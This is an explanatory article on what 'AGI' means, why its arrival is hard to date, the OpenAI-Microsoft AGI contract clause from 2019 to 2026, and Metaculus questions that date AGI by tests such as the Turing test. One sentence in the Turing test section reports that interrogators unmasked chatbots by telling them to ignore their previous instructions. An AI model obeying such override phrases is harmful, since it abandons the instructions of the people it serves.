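# Is there a "post-AGI world"? Dating the arrival of artificial general intelligence and forecasting what follows

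## What "AGI has arrived" and "after AGI" could mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Definitions differ over how wide the range must be, which people serve as the comparison and what test a system must pass. Several of the largest AI companies are trying to build AGI, and economists, forecasters and governments have begun to ask what society will look like once they succeed. People who ask this usually picture AGI arriving on some date and beginning a "post-AGI world" that differs in kind from the world before.

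That picture does not fit well with how people in the field use the word. Helen Toner, who studies AI policy, observed in a 2026 essay that serious people had announced the arrival of AGI in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still placed it a decade or more away. Both groups were looking at much the same systems. A good part of the dispute over dates comes from differences in what speakers mean by "AGI".

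### Where the term comes from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in a 1997 paper about war, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote it for a conference on molecular nanotechnology because he feared that factories and armies able to run without people would set off an arms race. He applied the term to machines that are at least as complex and fast as the human brain, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can be used wherever an industrial or military operation would otherwise need a human mind. They need not be conscious or built like a brain. Gubrud did not expect a moment when machines and humans would be equal. He argued that a machine that reproduced human intelligence would already outdo people, because it does not tire and its owners can copy it without twenty years of schooling.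 He also thought real systems would probably develop through unexpected forms, "bypassing human equivalence".

The term caught on through a book about machines with broad, human-level abilities, which the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing around 2002 under the provisional title "Real AI". Goertzel writes in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that friends were asked for a less controversial title, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Peter Voss, another researcher in the group, told an Intel podcast that he, Goertzel and Legg chose it together. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. The older label "strong AI" was passed over partly because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed a disparaging term for programs that played excellent chess.

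The word "general" originally distinguished AGI from "narrow" programs that could do only one task, such as reading postal codes or filtering spam. It described a direction for research without specifying an end point. Goertzel still calls the human level "an arbitrary point" in an interview with Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026). In the same article, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, distinguishes how many kinds of task a system can attempt from how well it does them, a distinction that later usage has blurred. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models, the text-predicting systems behind today's chatbots, were general but not very good. If generality is all that counts, AGI is several years old, and Agüera y Arcas argued as much in 2023. Joscha Bach, another researcher from the early AGI community, disagrees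 because he thinks a truly general system would learn from far less material than today's models do.

### What the definitions measure

Most definitions now in use measure one of four things.

Some definitions of AGI are based on mental abilities. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, describes AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities humans have. Researchers at his company have proposed a series of levels instead of a single threshold.

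Other definitions are based on economic work. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". Surveys of AI researchers use a stricter standard, high-level machine intelligence, which requires machines to outperform human workers at every task. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) describes a hiring test from Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. An AI agent passes if an employer sees it do the job and then hires it without knowing it is an AI. Mann sets the threshold at half of all jobs, weighted by pay.

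A third group looks at learning. François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI series of puzzle tests, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns skills it was not prepared for. He objects to the first two approaches because, with enough data and practice, a developer can make a system perform well on almost any known task, which reveals little about how it would cope with a new one. Fletcher and Khan find this emphasis on adaptation throughout the academic definitions, whereas companies tend to define AGI by tasks and work.

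The last group of definitions is based on AI's effects. The philanthropist Holden Karnofsky defined "transformative AI" in 2016 as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), forecasters often quantify this change, for example as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth.

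These definitions measure different things, so a system could meet one without meeting the others. In an imagined country, a company trains a system on the records of millions of offices. The system keeps books, drafts contracts, writes software and reads X-rays better than the people who do so now, at a tenth of the cost, and such jobs account for well over half of the country's economic output. Then a tester has it play a new card game without explaining the rules. An adult can work out the rules in half an hour by watching which plays win, but the system is still guessing after ten thousand hands. It is AGI by the charter's definition but falls far short of Chollet's. It is also not yet transformative by Karnofsky's definition, because nobody has put it to work on the day the company finishes training it.

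Jobs change, so a system that cannot learn might soon fail at them. The company can get round this by retraining the system every month, but much of the learning then happens in the company's data centres, supervised by its engineers. Whether this counts as AGI depends on whether "the system" means the program alone or the program together with the firm that updates it, and the charter's wording leaves this unclear.

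*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) applies a similar exercise to the real claim that AI systems are already AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim succeeds if tasks are counted individually and the claimant's list of tasks is accepted. It fails if the system must match the same adult across the whole range of abilities, including long-term memory. It also fails under Chollet's definition, and under the economic definition it remains undecided until someone shows machines replacing workers on a large scale. The scores deserve limited weight because a single author chose the definitions and did the scoring, and some of the evidence is out of date. The best competition entry of 2025 solved 24% of the hidden puzzles in the second ARC-AGI test; in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra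 reached 62.7% or 99.9% on the third, depending on how the testers connected it. Even with the better scores, two people can agree on every result and on the words "well-educated adult" and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

A better test might not settle whether AGI has arrived. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), from the AGI Society, which runs the field's annual conference, reports that no generally accepted test exists. It adds that even the organisation behind ARC-AGI warns against treating a near-perfect score as proof. Aguilera Briones doubts that evidence alone could ever settle the question, because people use "intelligence" both to describe and to praise, as they do "art" or "democracy", and competent speakers go on disputing such words after the facts are known.

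For a long time, the differences between these definitions had no practical consequences. Toner attributes the present confusion to AI's uneven capabilities, which are far above people's at some tasks and below them at others. A system can therefore meet one definition of AGI years before another, so the arrival date depends on the definition used. If machine abilities had risen evenly, a system would have met all the definitions at about the same time.

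### Three ways in which an arrival can be a discrete event

Even with a fixed definition of AGI, people who expect it to arrive on a particular date mean at least three different things by its arrival.

The first is a jump in capability. The research group AI Impacts measures such jumps in years of usual progress. A new program that improves on the last by as much as the earlier trend would have delivered in ten years is a ten-year discontinuity. In *Historic trends in chess AI*, the group applied this measure to the ratings of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018. It found no jump of more than ten years, and one of four years, in 2008. Chess is one narrow skill, so the result is weak evidence about AI in general, but it shows that suddenness can be measured.

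AGI's arrival can also have a specific date because people have agreed on a threshold. Even if capability rises smoothly, a contract, law or forecasting question can define the level that counts as AGI, much as the law sets the birthday on which a gradually maturing child becomes an adult.

The third possibility is that smooth growth has sudden consequences, as when a steadily rising river tops its embankment and floods a town. In Gubrud's arms race, self-copying weapons factories multiply along a smooth exponential curve, but a country that starts one doubling late faces an opponent with twice its forces, and a gap of a few doublings might let the leader strike without fear of retaliation.

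Any of these can happen alone. The chess jump of 2008 crossed no agreed line, and few people outside computer chess had reason to notice it. A system only slightly better than its predecessor could also meet the criteria of a forecasting question without anyone acting differently afterward. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect roughly this. In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), they argue that AGI does not mark a discontinuity in either AI systems or their effects on the world, and conclude that a company's declaration of AGI would give nobody a reason to act.

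The consequences of AI could change suddenly without a jump in the technology or an agreed threshold for AGI. Suppose running an AI accountant costs 101% of an accountant's wage one year and 99% the next. The technology has barely changed, but every employer now has a reason to switch. In practice the switch would be slower, because firms differ in their costs, habits and legal constraints. Sarma and colleagues cite research on the electrification of American factories, where productivity rose across the sector two to four decades after the first factories adopted electricity. They also warn against relying on that precedent, since software spreads faster than wiring. ChatGPT, for example, had 100 million users within two months. Abrupt consequences seem most likely where a few actors decide for everyone, as in war, or where a change is self-reinforcing. Toner's candidates for a real "phase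 change" include AI that automates all of AI research and AI that no longer needs people to supply its chips and energy.

Many arguments about AGI confuse progress in capability with its effects. A chart of steady progress is good evidence against a jump in capability, but weak evidence about whether the effects will be sudden once capability crosses some threshold. Sarma and colleagues (whose report was produced largely by language models, with human researchers directing and checking the work) also point out that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right, because one is dating the first capable system and the other its effects.

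### Vague boundaries

Even if everyone agreed on one definition, such as the charter's, some cases would be unclear. A system that does 5% of economically valuable work does not qualify, and one that does 95% does, but informed people would hesitate over some systems in between because "most" and "outperform" have no precise thresholds. The card-playing office system posed a different problem, since it clearly met some definitions and clearly failed others.

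The philosophical paradox of the heap also applies to AGI. Ten thousand grains of sand, piled up, make a heap, and removing one grain never turns a heap into something else. But repeating that step 9,999 times leaves a single grain that still counts as a heap, which is absurd, although each step looked harmless. By the same reasoning, if a system that is not AGI can never become AGI by gaining the ability to do one more small task, no system will ever be AGI.

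Philosophers disagree about which step fails. Timothy Williamson holds that some particular grain makes the difference and that nobody can know which. Kit Fine proposed instead considering every reasonable way of drawing the line. A statement is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither.

Nightfall shows how little this vagueness affects ordinary speech. No instant divides day from night, but noon is day and midnight is night wherever one reasonably draws the line. So "it was dark by midnight" is simply true, and friends can agree to meet after nightfall. But "night fell at 7:42 and not at 7:43" is true on some ways of drawing the line and false on others, and no better instrument would settle it. (On Williamson's view the question has an answer, but we cannot know it, so the friends are no better off.) Astronomers who need a precise time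 stipulate that twilight ends when the sun is 18 degrees below the horizon. This gives them the exact minute when the sun reaches that angle, not when night falls in the ordinary sense.

"Before AGI" and "after AGI" can work in the same way. 1990 was before AGI by any definition in use, and a world in which machines did every job better than people would be after AGI by nearly all of them. But there may be no answer to whether AGI arrived in one particular year or two years later, even with full knowledge of both years' systems, unless a contract or forecasting question defines what counts.

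The comparison with dusk makes the arrival of AGI look simpler than it is, in two ways. First, evenings darken along one scale, while AI improves along many at different speeds, so careful observers may disagree even about which of two systems is closer to AGI. Second, dusk ends within an hour or two in a night that everyone recognises, but AI might keep changing the world for decades without settling into a state that deserves a name. If the transition lasts twenty years, a forecast of life "after AGI" leaves out half of a person's career.

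### What a "meaningful role" for people may mean

Writers who look beyond the transition to AGI often ask whether people will keep a meaningful role, which can refer to at least three different hopes. People may hope that others will still need their work. They may hope to keep making the important decisions, as voters, officials, owners or commanders. Or they may hope for activities worth doing, whether or not anyone else depends on the result.

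Gubrud's paper touches on all three losses. Gubrud predicts that wage labour will "evaporate" as an organising principle of the world, leaving city populations stranded without work. He points out that people have always restrained war because they tire, make mistakes and resist, and that a fully automated military would obey orders without delay or resistance. He also imagines idle populations asking what they have to look forward to.

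In ordinary life, some of these hopes can easily be met without the others. A retired teacher is no longer needed at work but still has a vote and a garden. An army badly needs its conscripts but lets them decide almost nothing. Chess programs have been stronger than the best human players since around the turn of the century, so nobody needs a person to find the best move, but millions of people still play.

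It is less clear whether a whole society could fulfil some of these hopes without the others. Workers whom others need can strike, and soldiers whom a government needs can refuse to march, so people's influence over decisions may depend partly on demand for their labour. If it does, losing the first role would endanger the second, but if laws and elections can preserve that influence on their own, a population could stop working and still govern. People who fill the third role, by gardening or playing chess, still need an income from somewhere. Some work is also hard to assign to a single role, because customers value it for who does it. Gubrud thought that poorer countries might come to live on tourism and hand-made goods.

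## The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft, 2019 to 2026

From 2019 to 2026, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft included a condition about AGI. OpenAI let Microsoft use its technology in return for money and computing power, but only if the technology fell short of AGI. Over those years, the two companies changed who would judge whether AGI had arrived, what would happen if it had and, according to one report, the test for it. They dropped the AGI condition in April 2026.

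Most of the contract was secret. OpenAI summarised parts of it in blog posts, and other parts came out in documents leaked to the press and exhibits in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, brought against both companies.

### A mission statement becomes a contract term

In its charter of April 2018, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That was precise enough for a mission statement, since no obligations took effect when a system met the definition. The charter's one practical commitment depended on a forecast rather than on AGI's arrival. OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

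OpenAI soon needed more money than donors were giving. In August 2018 its chief executive, Sam Altman, sent Musk a term sheet for a new for-profit arm. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* quotes the term sheet's warning that investors should think of their money as a donation because nobody could be sure "what role money will play in a post-AGI world".

Microsoft invested $1 billion the following July and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and its preferred partner for selling "pre-AGI technologies" (OpenAI, 2019). Greg Brockman, another founder, wrote the announcement, which described AGI as a system that can master a field to the level of a world expert, and master more fields than any one person. This differs from the charter's standard, because a system could do most paid work better than the people who now do it without reaching the top of any science.

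The contract used the charter's standard, but the public learned this only in 2026, when the 36-page agreement became a trial exhibit. The Verge's *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* quotes the definition as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The charter uses the plural "systems", so a collection of specialised programs, such as one for bookkeeping and another for contract law, might meet its definition but not the contract's.

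According to OpenAI's description of its own structure, quoted in Fortune (2024), "the board determines when we've attained AGI" and Microsoft's licences cover only pre-AGI technology. GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 court documents, reported that a declaration of AGI by the board would have cut Microsoft off from future models. Microsoft had no seat on the board, but it could veto changes to OpenAI's structure because it had put in 85% of the partners' money.

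OpenAI would thus decide whether AGI had arrived, and it stood to gain if the answer was yes. In 2019 that probably seemed harmless to Microsoft, because AGI looked remote. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology, and that the licence fees would pay for building AGI. As the models improved, the clause gave OpenAI bargaining power, even if it never declared AGI. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early, and according to Fortune (2025), observers saw the board's power as a way to end or change Microsoft's rights. Making the declaration would have been risky, since OpenAI depended on Microsoft's data centres and a declaration that Microsoft thought false would very likely have ended in court.

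### The reported test of $100 billion in profit

In December 2024 the technology news site The Information reported, based on documents OpenAI had given to investors, that the companies had agreed on a different test in 2023. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" that its earliest investors could claim, about $100 billion (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*).

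The reported wording concerns an ability to earn $100 billion in total profits, but some accounts soon changed this. heise online's *General artificial intelligence* says a model counts as AGI once it generates the $100 billion, and Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* assumes that the sum is annual.

The $100 billion figure makes sense because OpenAI's for-profit arm capped investors' returns, and that was roughly the most the early investors could ever receive. A test set at that level would let them collect the full amount before their rights lapsed. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) describes Microsoft planning documents from early 2023 that contain a target of similar size.

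If the report is right, the new test shifted the advantage to Microsoft, because the board could no longer end the licence by declaring a capable but unprofitable model to be AGI. OpenAI expected to lose about $5 billion in 2024, and Thurrott concluded that the partnership would last "basically forever". Even in May 2026, a Microsoft executive testified that the company's total revenue from the relationship was about $9.5 billion, according to Quartz (2026). It is less clear who would have applied the test. In July 2024 OpenAI's public description still gave the decision to the board, so perhaps the board had to apply the test, or perhaps a declaration required both the board's decision and a met test.

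A profit test is much easier to judge than the charter's definition, because profits appear in audited accounts. Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, a column written shortly before the clause ended, lists what a judge of the charter's definition would have to settle: which humans the system must outperform, how to value jobs whose economic worth is hard to state, and whether anyone can measure performance before employers have put the system to work. The word "ability" makes the profit test somewhat harder to judge, because two companies can agree on every past account and still disagree about what a system could earn.

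Reuters compares the clause with catastrophe bonds, whose buyers take on part of an insurer's losses from a hurricane or flood. Early bonds had vague triggers, and one dispute over a 2008 hurricane lasted five years. Newer bonds may use a measurement as the trigger, such as the wind speed at a named place. Anyone can check that measurement, but a storm can wreck a town while the measured speed stays below the threshold. Insurers call this mismatch basis risk.

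The $100 billion test was a poor measure of what a system could do, because profit also depends on wages, chip prices and competitors. A chatbot that could not do any one job by itself might earn the money from advertising. Because the test counted total profits, a business making a steady $5 billion a year would pass it in twenty years even if its system never improved. Conversely, a system that outdid people at most work might earn its maker very little if several rivals sold equally good ones and competition pushed the price down to the cost of running them.

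### The expert panel

In 2025 OpenAI wanted to convert its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that may pursue a social purpose alongside profit. A large investment led by the Japanese firm SoftBank depended on the conversion, which Microsoft could veto. GeekWire's documents show that the two companies negotiated on this basis through the autumn. Under the terms that OpenAI (2025) published on 28 October, Microsoft received about 27% of the new company, worth roughly $135 billion. OpenAI could no longer decide alone whether it had reached AGI, because an independent panel of experts would have to verify its declaration.

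A "yes" now had different effects on different rights:

| What Microsoft had | Without a verified AGI | After a verified AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Use of OpenAI's models and products | Until 2032 | Until 2032, including models built after AGI |
| Exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and to hosting the interface through which other firms' software calls its models | Continued | Ended |
| Access to confidential research methods | Until 2030 | Ended |
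| A share of OpenAI's revenue | Continued | Ended |

Microsoft had therefore secured what it most feared losing. OpenAI still had good reason to want AGI declared, because it was paying Microsoft a share of its revenue. Reuters puts that share at about 20%, and GeekWire puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at more than $20 billion, so the payments were roughly $4 billion a year. However, a declaration could also have lifted a restriction on Microsoft as a competitor. Microsoft had gained the right to pursue AGI by itself, but if it used OpenAI's technology to do so, it had to keep its models below a limit on computing power until OpenAI declared AGI.

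The two chief executives' public remarks fitted their companies' interests. Altman said on a podcast in late 2025 that "we built AGI" and that it had not changed the world much. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, who stood to lose if AGI was found to have been reached, had said that the real benchmark would be a world economy growing at 10%. These remarks, both reported by Reuters, suggest why neither company would have wanted the other to decide the question, though they do not show that either man was insincere. The Decoder also points out that Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" in August, two months before the companies signed an agreement that relied on it.

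A panel can remove this conflict of interest if its members are really independent. It can also set a date when the facts don't determine one, as astronomers do for nightfall. For the purposes of the contract, AGI would have arrived on the day the panel gave its verdict.

A panel cannot make up for a missing definition. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI*, the companies did not announce the panel's members, its criteria or what they meant by AGI. Given the same evidence, an expert who thinks, as François Chollet does, that intelligence is the efficient learning of new skills would vote differently from one who counts the jobs AI can do, so the choice of members might have decided the outcome. Reuters mentions drug company mergers in which part of the price depends on approval by the US Food and Drug Administration, which also relies on expert judgement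 but is independent of the parties and applies published standards. The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft may have supplied such standards, but it was unpublished, so outsiders could not check.

The panel also could not start a review on its own. It could have stopped OpenAI from declaring AGI too early, but if OpenAI had chosen not to declare AGI, the published terms gave Microsoft no way to force a decision.

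Altman's podcast remark had no effect on the contract. Revenue sharing, which a verified declaration of AGI would have ended, was still running on 27 February 2026, when OpenAI (2026) published a joint statement with Microsoft. The companies wrote that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged, but they did not print the definition. The statement accompanied a new round of investment in OpenAI that included Amazon. Reuters cites a report by The Information that part of Amazon's money could depend on OpenAI reaching AGI or going public. At about the same time, Altman told CNBC that OpenAI was no longer making deals that stop at AGI, because he expected AGI soon. That is consistent with the reported Amazon condition, which would release money when AGI arrived.

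### Fixed dates replace the trigger

The arrangement lasted two more months. On 27 April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft's licence would still run to 2032 but would no longer be exclusive, and that OpenAI could sell its products through any cloud provider. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of revenue through 2030, subject to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft would stop paying a revenue share to OpenAI.

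The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison took its phrase about technology progress to mean that the clause was dead, and The Verge concluded the same. OpenAI will pay Microsoft until 2030 or until total payments reach the cap, regardless of any claim about AGI. Under the published terms, neither company gains or loses anything from the other by declaring or denying AGI.

### Why the companies dropped the clause

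The clause may have failed partly because nobody can date AGI. Reuters had warned that the vagueness of the event and the sums at stake made a dispute "almost inevitable", and OpenAI said the amendment added clarity and predictability. The company was also moving away from the term. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes new principles, published the day before the amendment, that place less emphasis on AGI than the charter did.

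OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly renegotiated because OpenAI planned to sell its products through Amazon's cloud, which Microsoft thought might breach their contract (The Information, cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*). *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) reports other commercial motives suggested by analysts at a firm that advises Microsoft's customers. Wes Miller thought the new terms would ease regulators' worries about customers being locked in to Microsoft. David Berry thought Microsoft was reducing its exposure to OpenAI while it worked with OpenAI's rival Anthropic. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Reuters noted how much OpenAI's finances would change if it stopped paying Microsoft a fifth of its revenue.

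These motives explain the timing well, because the quarrel over Amazon would have forced new negotiations even if there had been an exact test for AGI. They explain less well why the companies also removed AGI from the revenue share. The companies could have let OpenAI sell through Amazon and kept the panel for the payments. Uncertainty about when the payments would stop was probably a problem in itself.

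But an unpredictable event can still be easy to date once it happens. If a royalty ended on the day a certain volcano erupted, investors would dislike the uncertainty, but everyone would later agree on the date. The amendment is good evidence that both companies preferred known dates to an unknown one. It is only weak evidence that a panel could not have reached a verdict, because the companies dropped the question before any panel had verified an answer.

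The vagueness of "AGI" probably did more damage under the original terms, when OpenAI decided whether AGI had been reached and stood to gain from deciding that it had, while Microsoft stood to lose access to every future model. The agreement of October 2025 had already removed most of that danger by extending Microsoft's licence to 2032 whether or not AGI arrived.

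## Metaculus questions that date AGI by a list of tests

OpenAI and Microsoft never published the standard their expert panel would have used. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, has had public tests for general AI since 2020, and anyone can forecast when a system will pass them. The platform scores forecasts, so each question needs resolution criteria, which are written conditions for deciding when the event has happened. Without them, a forecaster who took "AGI" to mean a system that can do office work and one who took it to mean a system that can do Nobel-level science could both claim to have been right.

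On a question about a date, each user assigns probabilities to possible dates. Metaculus combines these forecasts and displays the median, the date by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened, according to the combined forecast. It also shows the range that holds the middle half of the probability, which for AGI usually spans several years.

### The four tests for "weakly general" AI

The older question opened on 18 January 2020, at a time when surveys of AI researchers gave dates from 2040 to well past 2100. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, hoped that forecasters could narrow this range. According to an early text of the question, Metaculus' *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), a typical college-educated person could easily complete all the tests. A single AI system must:

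- reliably pass a Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation, of the type that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest;
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which consists of sentences such as "The trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big", where a reader needs common sense to work out what "it" is;
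- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, using only images of the pages;
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the normal controls, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be "unified": able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam problem or describe its progress while it plays a game. This condition excludes a bundle of four specialised programs presented as one system.

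A public demonstration or a "confident credible statement" by developers that their system could pass settles the question. If people dispute the claim, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice vote on it. The official date is the day someone first described the system and its capabilities in public, even if the vote comes months later, so AGI could be dated to a day when nobody recognized it. Under the Microsoft contract, the date would be the day of the panel's verdict.

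The early text also required the system's training data to contain fewer than ten SAT exams. Metaculus has since dropped that limit. Developers who train on much of the internet would have struggled to prove they had met it.

### The stricter question

Seven months later, Barnett (2020) set harder tests in *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* The tests need only be ones that "at least some humans" can pass. Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, reproduces the question's full terms for its own market.

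The Turing test in this version lasts two hours, and participants can send images and audio as well as text. The judges are told to ask difficult questions that favour the human participants. The system must also control a robot that assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent, from written instructions. The other two tests are standard benchmarks. The system must average 90% on a large set of exam questions from many academic fields, and its first answer must be correct on 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems. At first it also had to reach 75% in every exam subject, but the copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* shows that Metaculus had removed that minimum by March 2026.

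The stricter question is still only a rough guide to AGI as most people use the term. A system that could do every desk job would fail the tests if it weren't connected to a capable robot. A system could also pass every test and still be unable to learn a new job. A very small market on Manifold gave a 76% chance that the strict question is too weak to identify AGI.

### Which tests AI systems have passed

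Neither question has resolved, as far as the public record shows. The strict one was open in early December 2026, and the weak one was open in the second half of that year, when Metaculus last recorded a median for it.

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, counted three of the four tests for weak AGI as met. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that he said GPT-3 had passed the Winograd test, GPT-4 the SAT and GPT-4.5 the Turing test, which left only the Atari game.

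The SAT claim is the safest of the three. GPT-3, released in 2020, probably scored below 90% on the more robust sets of Winograd sentences, but few people would expect today's models to fail. The Turing test claim is more doubtful, for reasons given below. Mollick also counts results from three models, while the question requires a single model. This matters less now, because one current model can very probably pass both the Winograd test and the SAT test.

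No developer appears to have announced that a general-purpose system has learned Montezuma's Revenge under the conditions the question sets. The game is hard for programs that learn by trial and error, because a player must make a long series of correct moves before scoring anything, and random attempts almost never produce one. A system that reads text could already know the solution from written guides, and the criteria do not make clear whether that counts as learning the game.

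Leading models very probably meet the exam threshold in the strict set of tests. The programming test is harder to judge, since mistakes in the benchmark's answers may lower scores. Nobody appears to have staged the two-hour Turing test or had a general AI system build the model Ferrari.

### The Loebner Prize and the Turing test

Alan Turing proposed his test in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both trying to seem human. The machine passes if the interrogator cannot reliably tell which one is the person.

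Hugh Loebner agreed in 1990 to fund a contest based on this idea. *The Turing Test Today* lists a gold medal and $100,000 for the first program whose answers nobody could tell from a person's, and a bronze medal and $2,000 each year for the most humanlike entrant. By 2005 there was also a silver medal worth $25,000. In *It's That Time of Year Again*, Stern (2005) believed that no program had ever won more than bronze. Shieber (1993) argued in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* that the contest had no clear purpose and that its design prevented any useful outcome.

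A 2023 post, *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, describes the 2018 final. In each of four rounds, four judges each questioned a program and a person for 25 minutes, and a program needed to fool half the judges to win silver. The organisers held the contest once more in 2019, without judges, and then ended it. The post calls this the hardest of the four weak tests because it is the only adversarial one, so a judge who finds a weakness can keep pressing on it. Forecasters at the time gave a 25% chance that a system would meet all four criteria by July 2024, which the post describes as hard to imagine.

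*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, March 2025) reported that a language model had passed the original three-party version of Turing's test. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system side by side for five minutes, then chose which one was human. A system that nobody could tell from a person would be chosen as the human half the time.

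Jones and Bergen told some of the models to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. With this persona, interrogators chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of its games, significantly more often than they chose the real person. They chose Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B in 56%. Without the persona, the rates fell to 36% for GPT-4.5 and 38% for LLaMa. Interrogators chose GPT-4o, tested only without a persona, in 21% of its games, and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, in 23%.

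Because five minutes is short, the published version of the study, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), added 396 games of 15 minutes each with 205 new participants. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. Interrogators chose GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%, according to *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026).

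The experiment is good evidence that people cannot reliably spot a well-instructed chatbot in a short conversation, but weak evidence about intelligence. GPT-4o could do far more than ELIZA but did no better in the test, and changing the instructions roughly doubled GPT-4.5's score without making it more capable. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They often based their verdicts on style, such as a typing mistake. Bergen told UC San Diego that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness".

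It also leaves the Metaculus criterion unsettled. Metaculus administrators have interpreted the Loebner standard as requiring reasonably well-informed judges. In Jones and Bergen's study, interrogators did best when they typed something strange or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, and informed judges would presumably use such tricks more often. A system that fools most students for five minutes might still fail against four experts who have 25 minutes each.

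For decades, people treated the Turing test as a landmark for machine intelligence. When a machine passed a well-designed version, there was no visible break in the economy or daily life. In the months after the first results, Metaculus forecasters' median date for the weak question moved later.

### How the forecasts moved

The table gives the medians that Metaculus displayed at different times.

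| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI (strict question) |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 2 October 2027 | |
| February 2025 | 2026 | 4 April 2030 |
| June 2025 | 7 February 2027 | |
| September 2025 | 16 April 2027 | |
| October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | October 2033, then June 2033 |
| March 2026 | April 2028 | September 2032 |
| June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 |
| Second half of 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |
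| Early December 2026 | | 15 April 2030 |

Between February 2025 and June 2026, the weak question's median moved about two years later in 16 months, so the event seemed further off at the end than at the start. AI systems improved a great deal over the same period. An older forecast drifted in the same way. When a Manifold user opened the market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, the Metaculus median was 18 October 2025. On that date, the median was about two years away.

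Part of the shift is arithmetic. In June 2025, Metaculus showed a quarter of the probability before 20 November 2025, half before February 2027 and three quarters before December 2029. Suppose a forecaster held exactly these views and learned nothing by 20 November except that the question was still open. The first quarter of the probability is now gone, and half of what remains lies before the old 62.5% point. That point falls somewhere around the first half of 2028, which is close to the median of April 2028 that Metaculus showed the following March. Waiting alone could therefore have produced much of the delay, without anyone lowering their opinion of AI. (The calculation is rough, since the question can resolve with a date in the past and forecasters may keep some probability there.)

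The criteria also give forecasters reasons to expect a long wait. No organisation awards the Loebner silver medal any more, so someone would have to stage a similar test and persuade others that it was comparable. Teaching a general system to play Montezuma's Revenge, a video game from 1984, would bring a developer little money or prestige. A trader in the Manifold market bet against weak AGI by the end of 2025 because of that game and the "unified system" requirement. A developer could skip the demonstrations by credibly stating that its system would pass, but it has little reason to do so. If these obstacles are keeping the question open, the median is mostly a forecast of when somebody will choose to run the tests.

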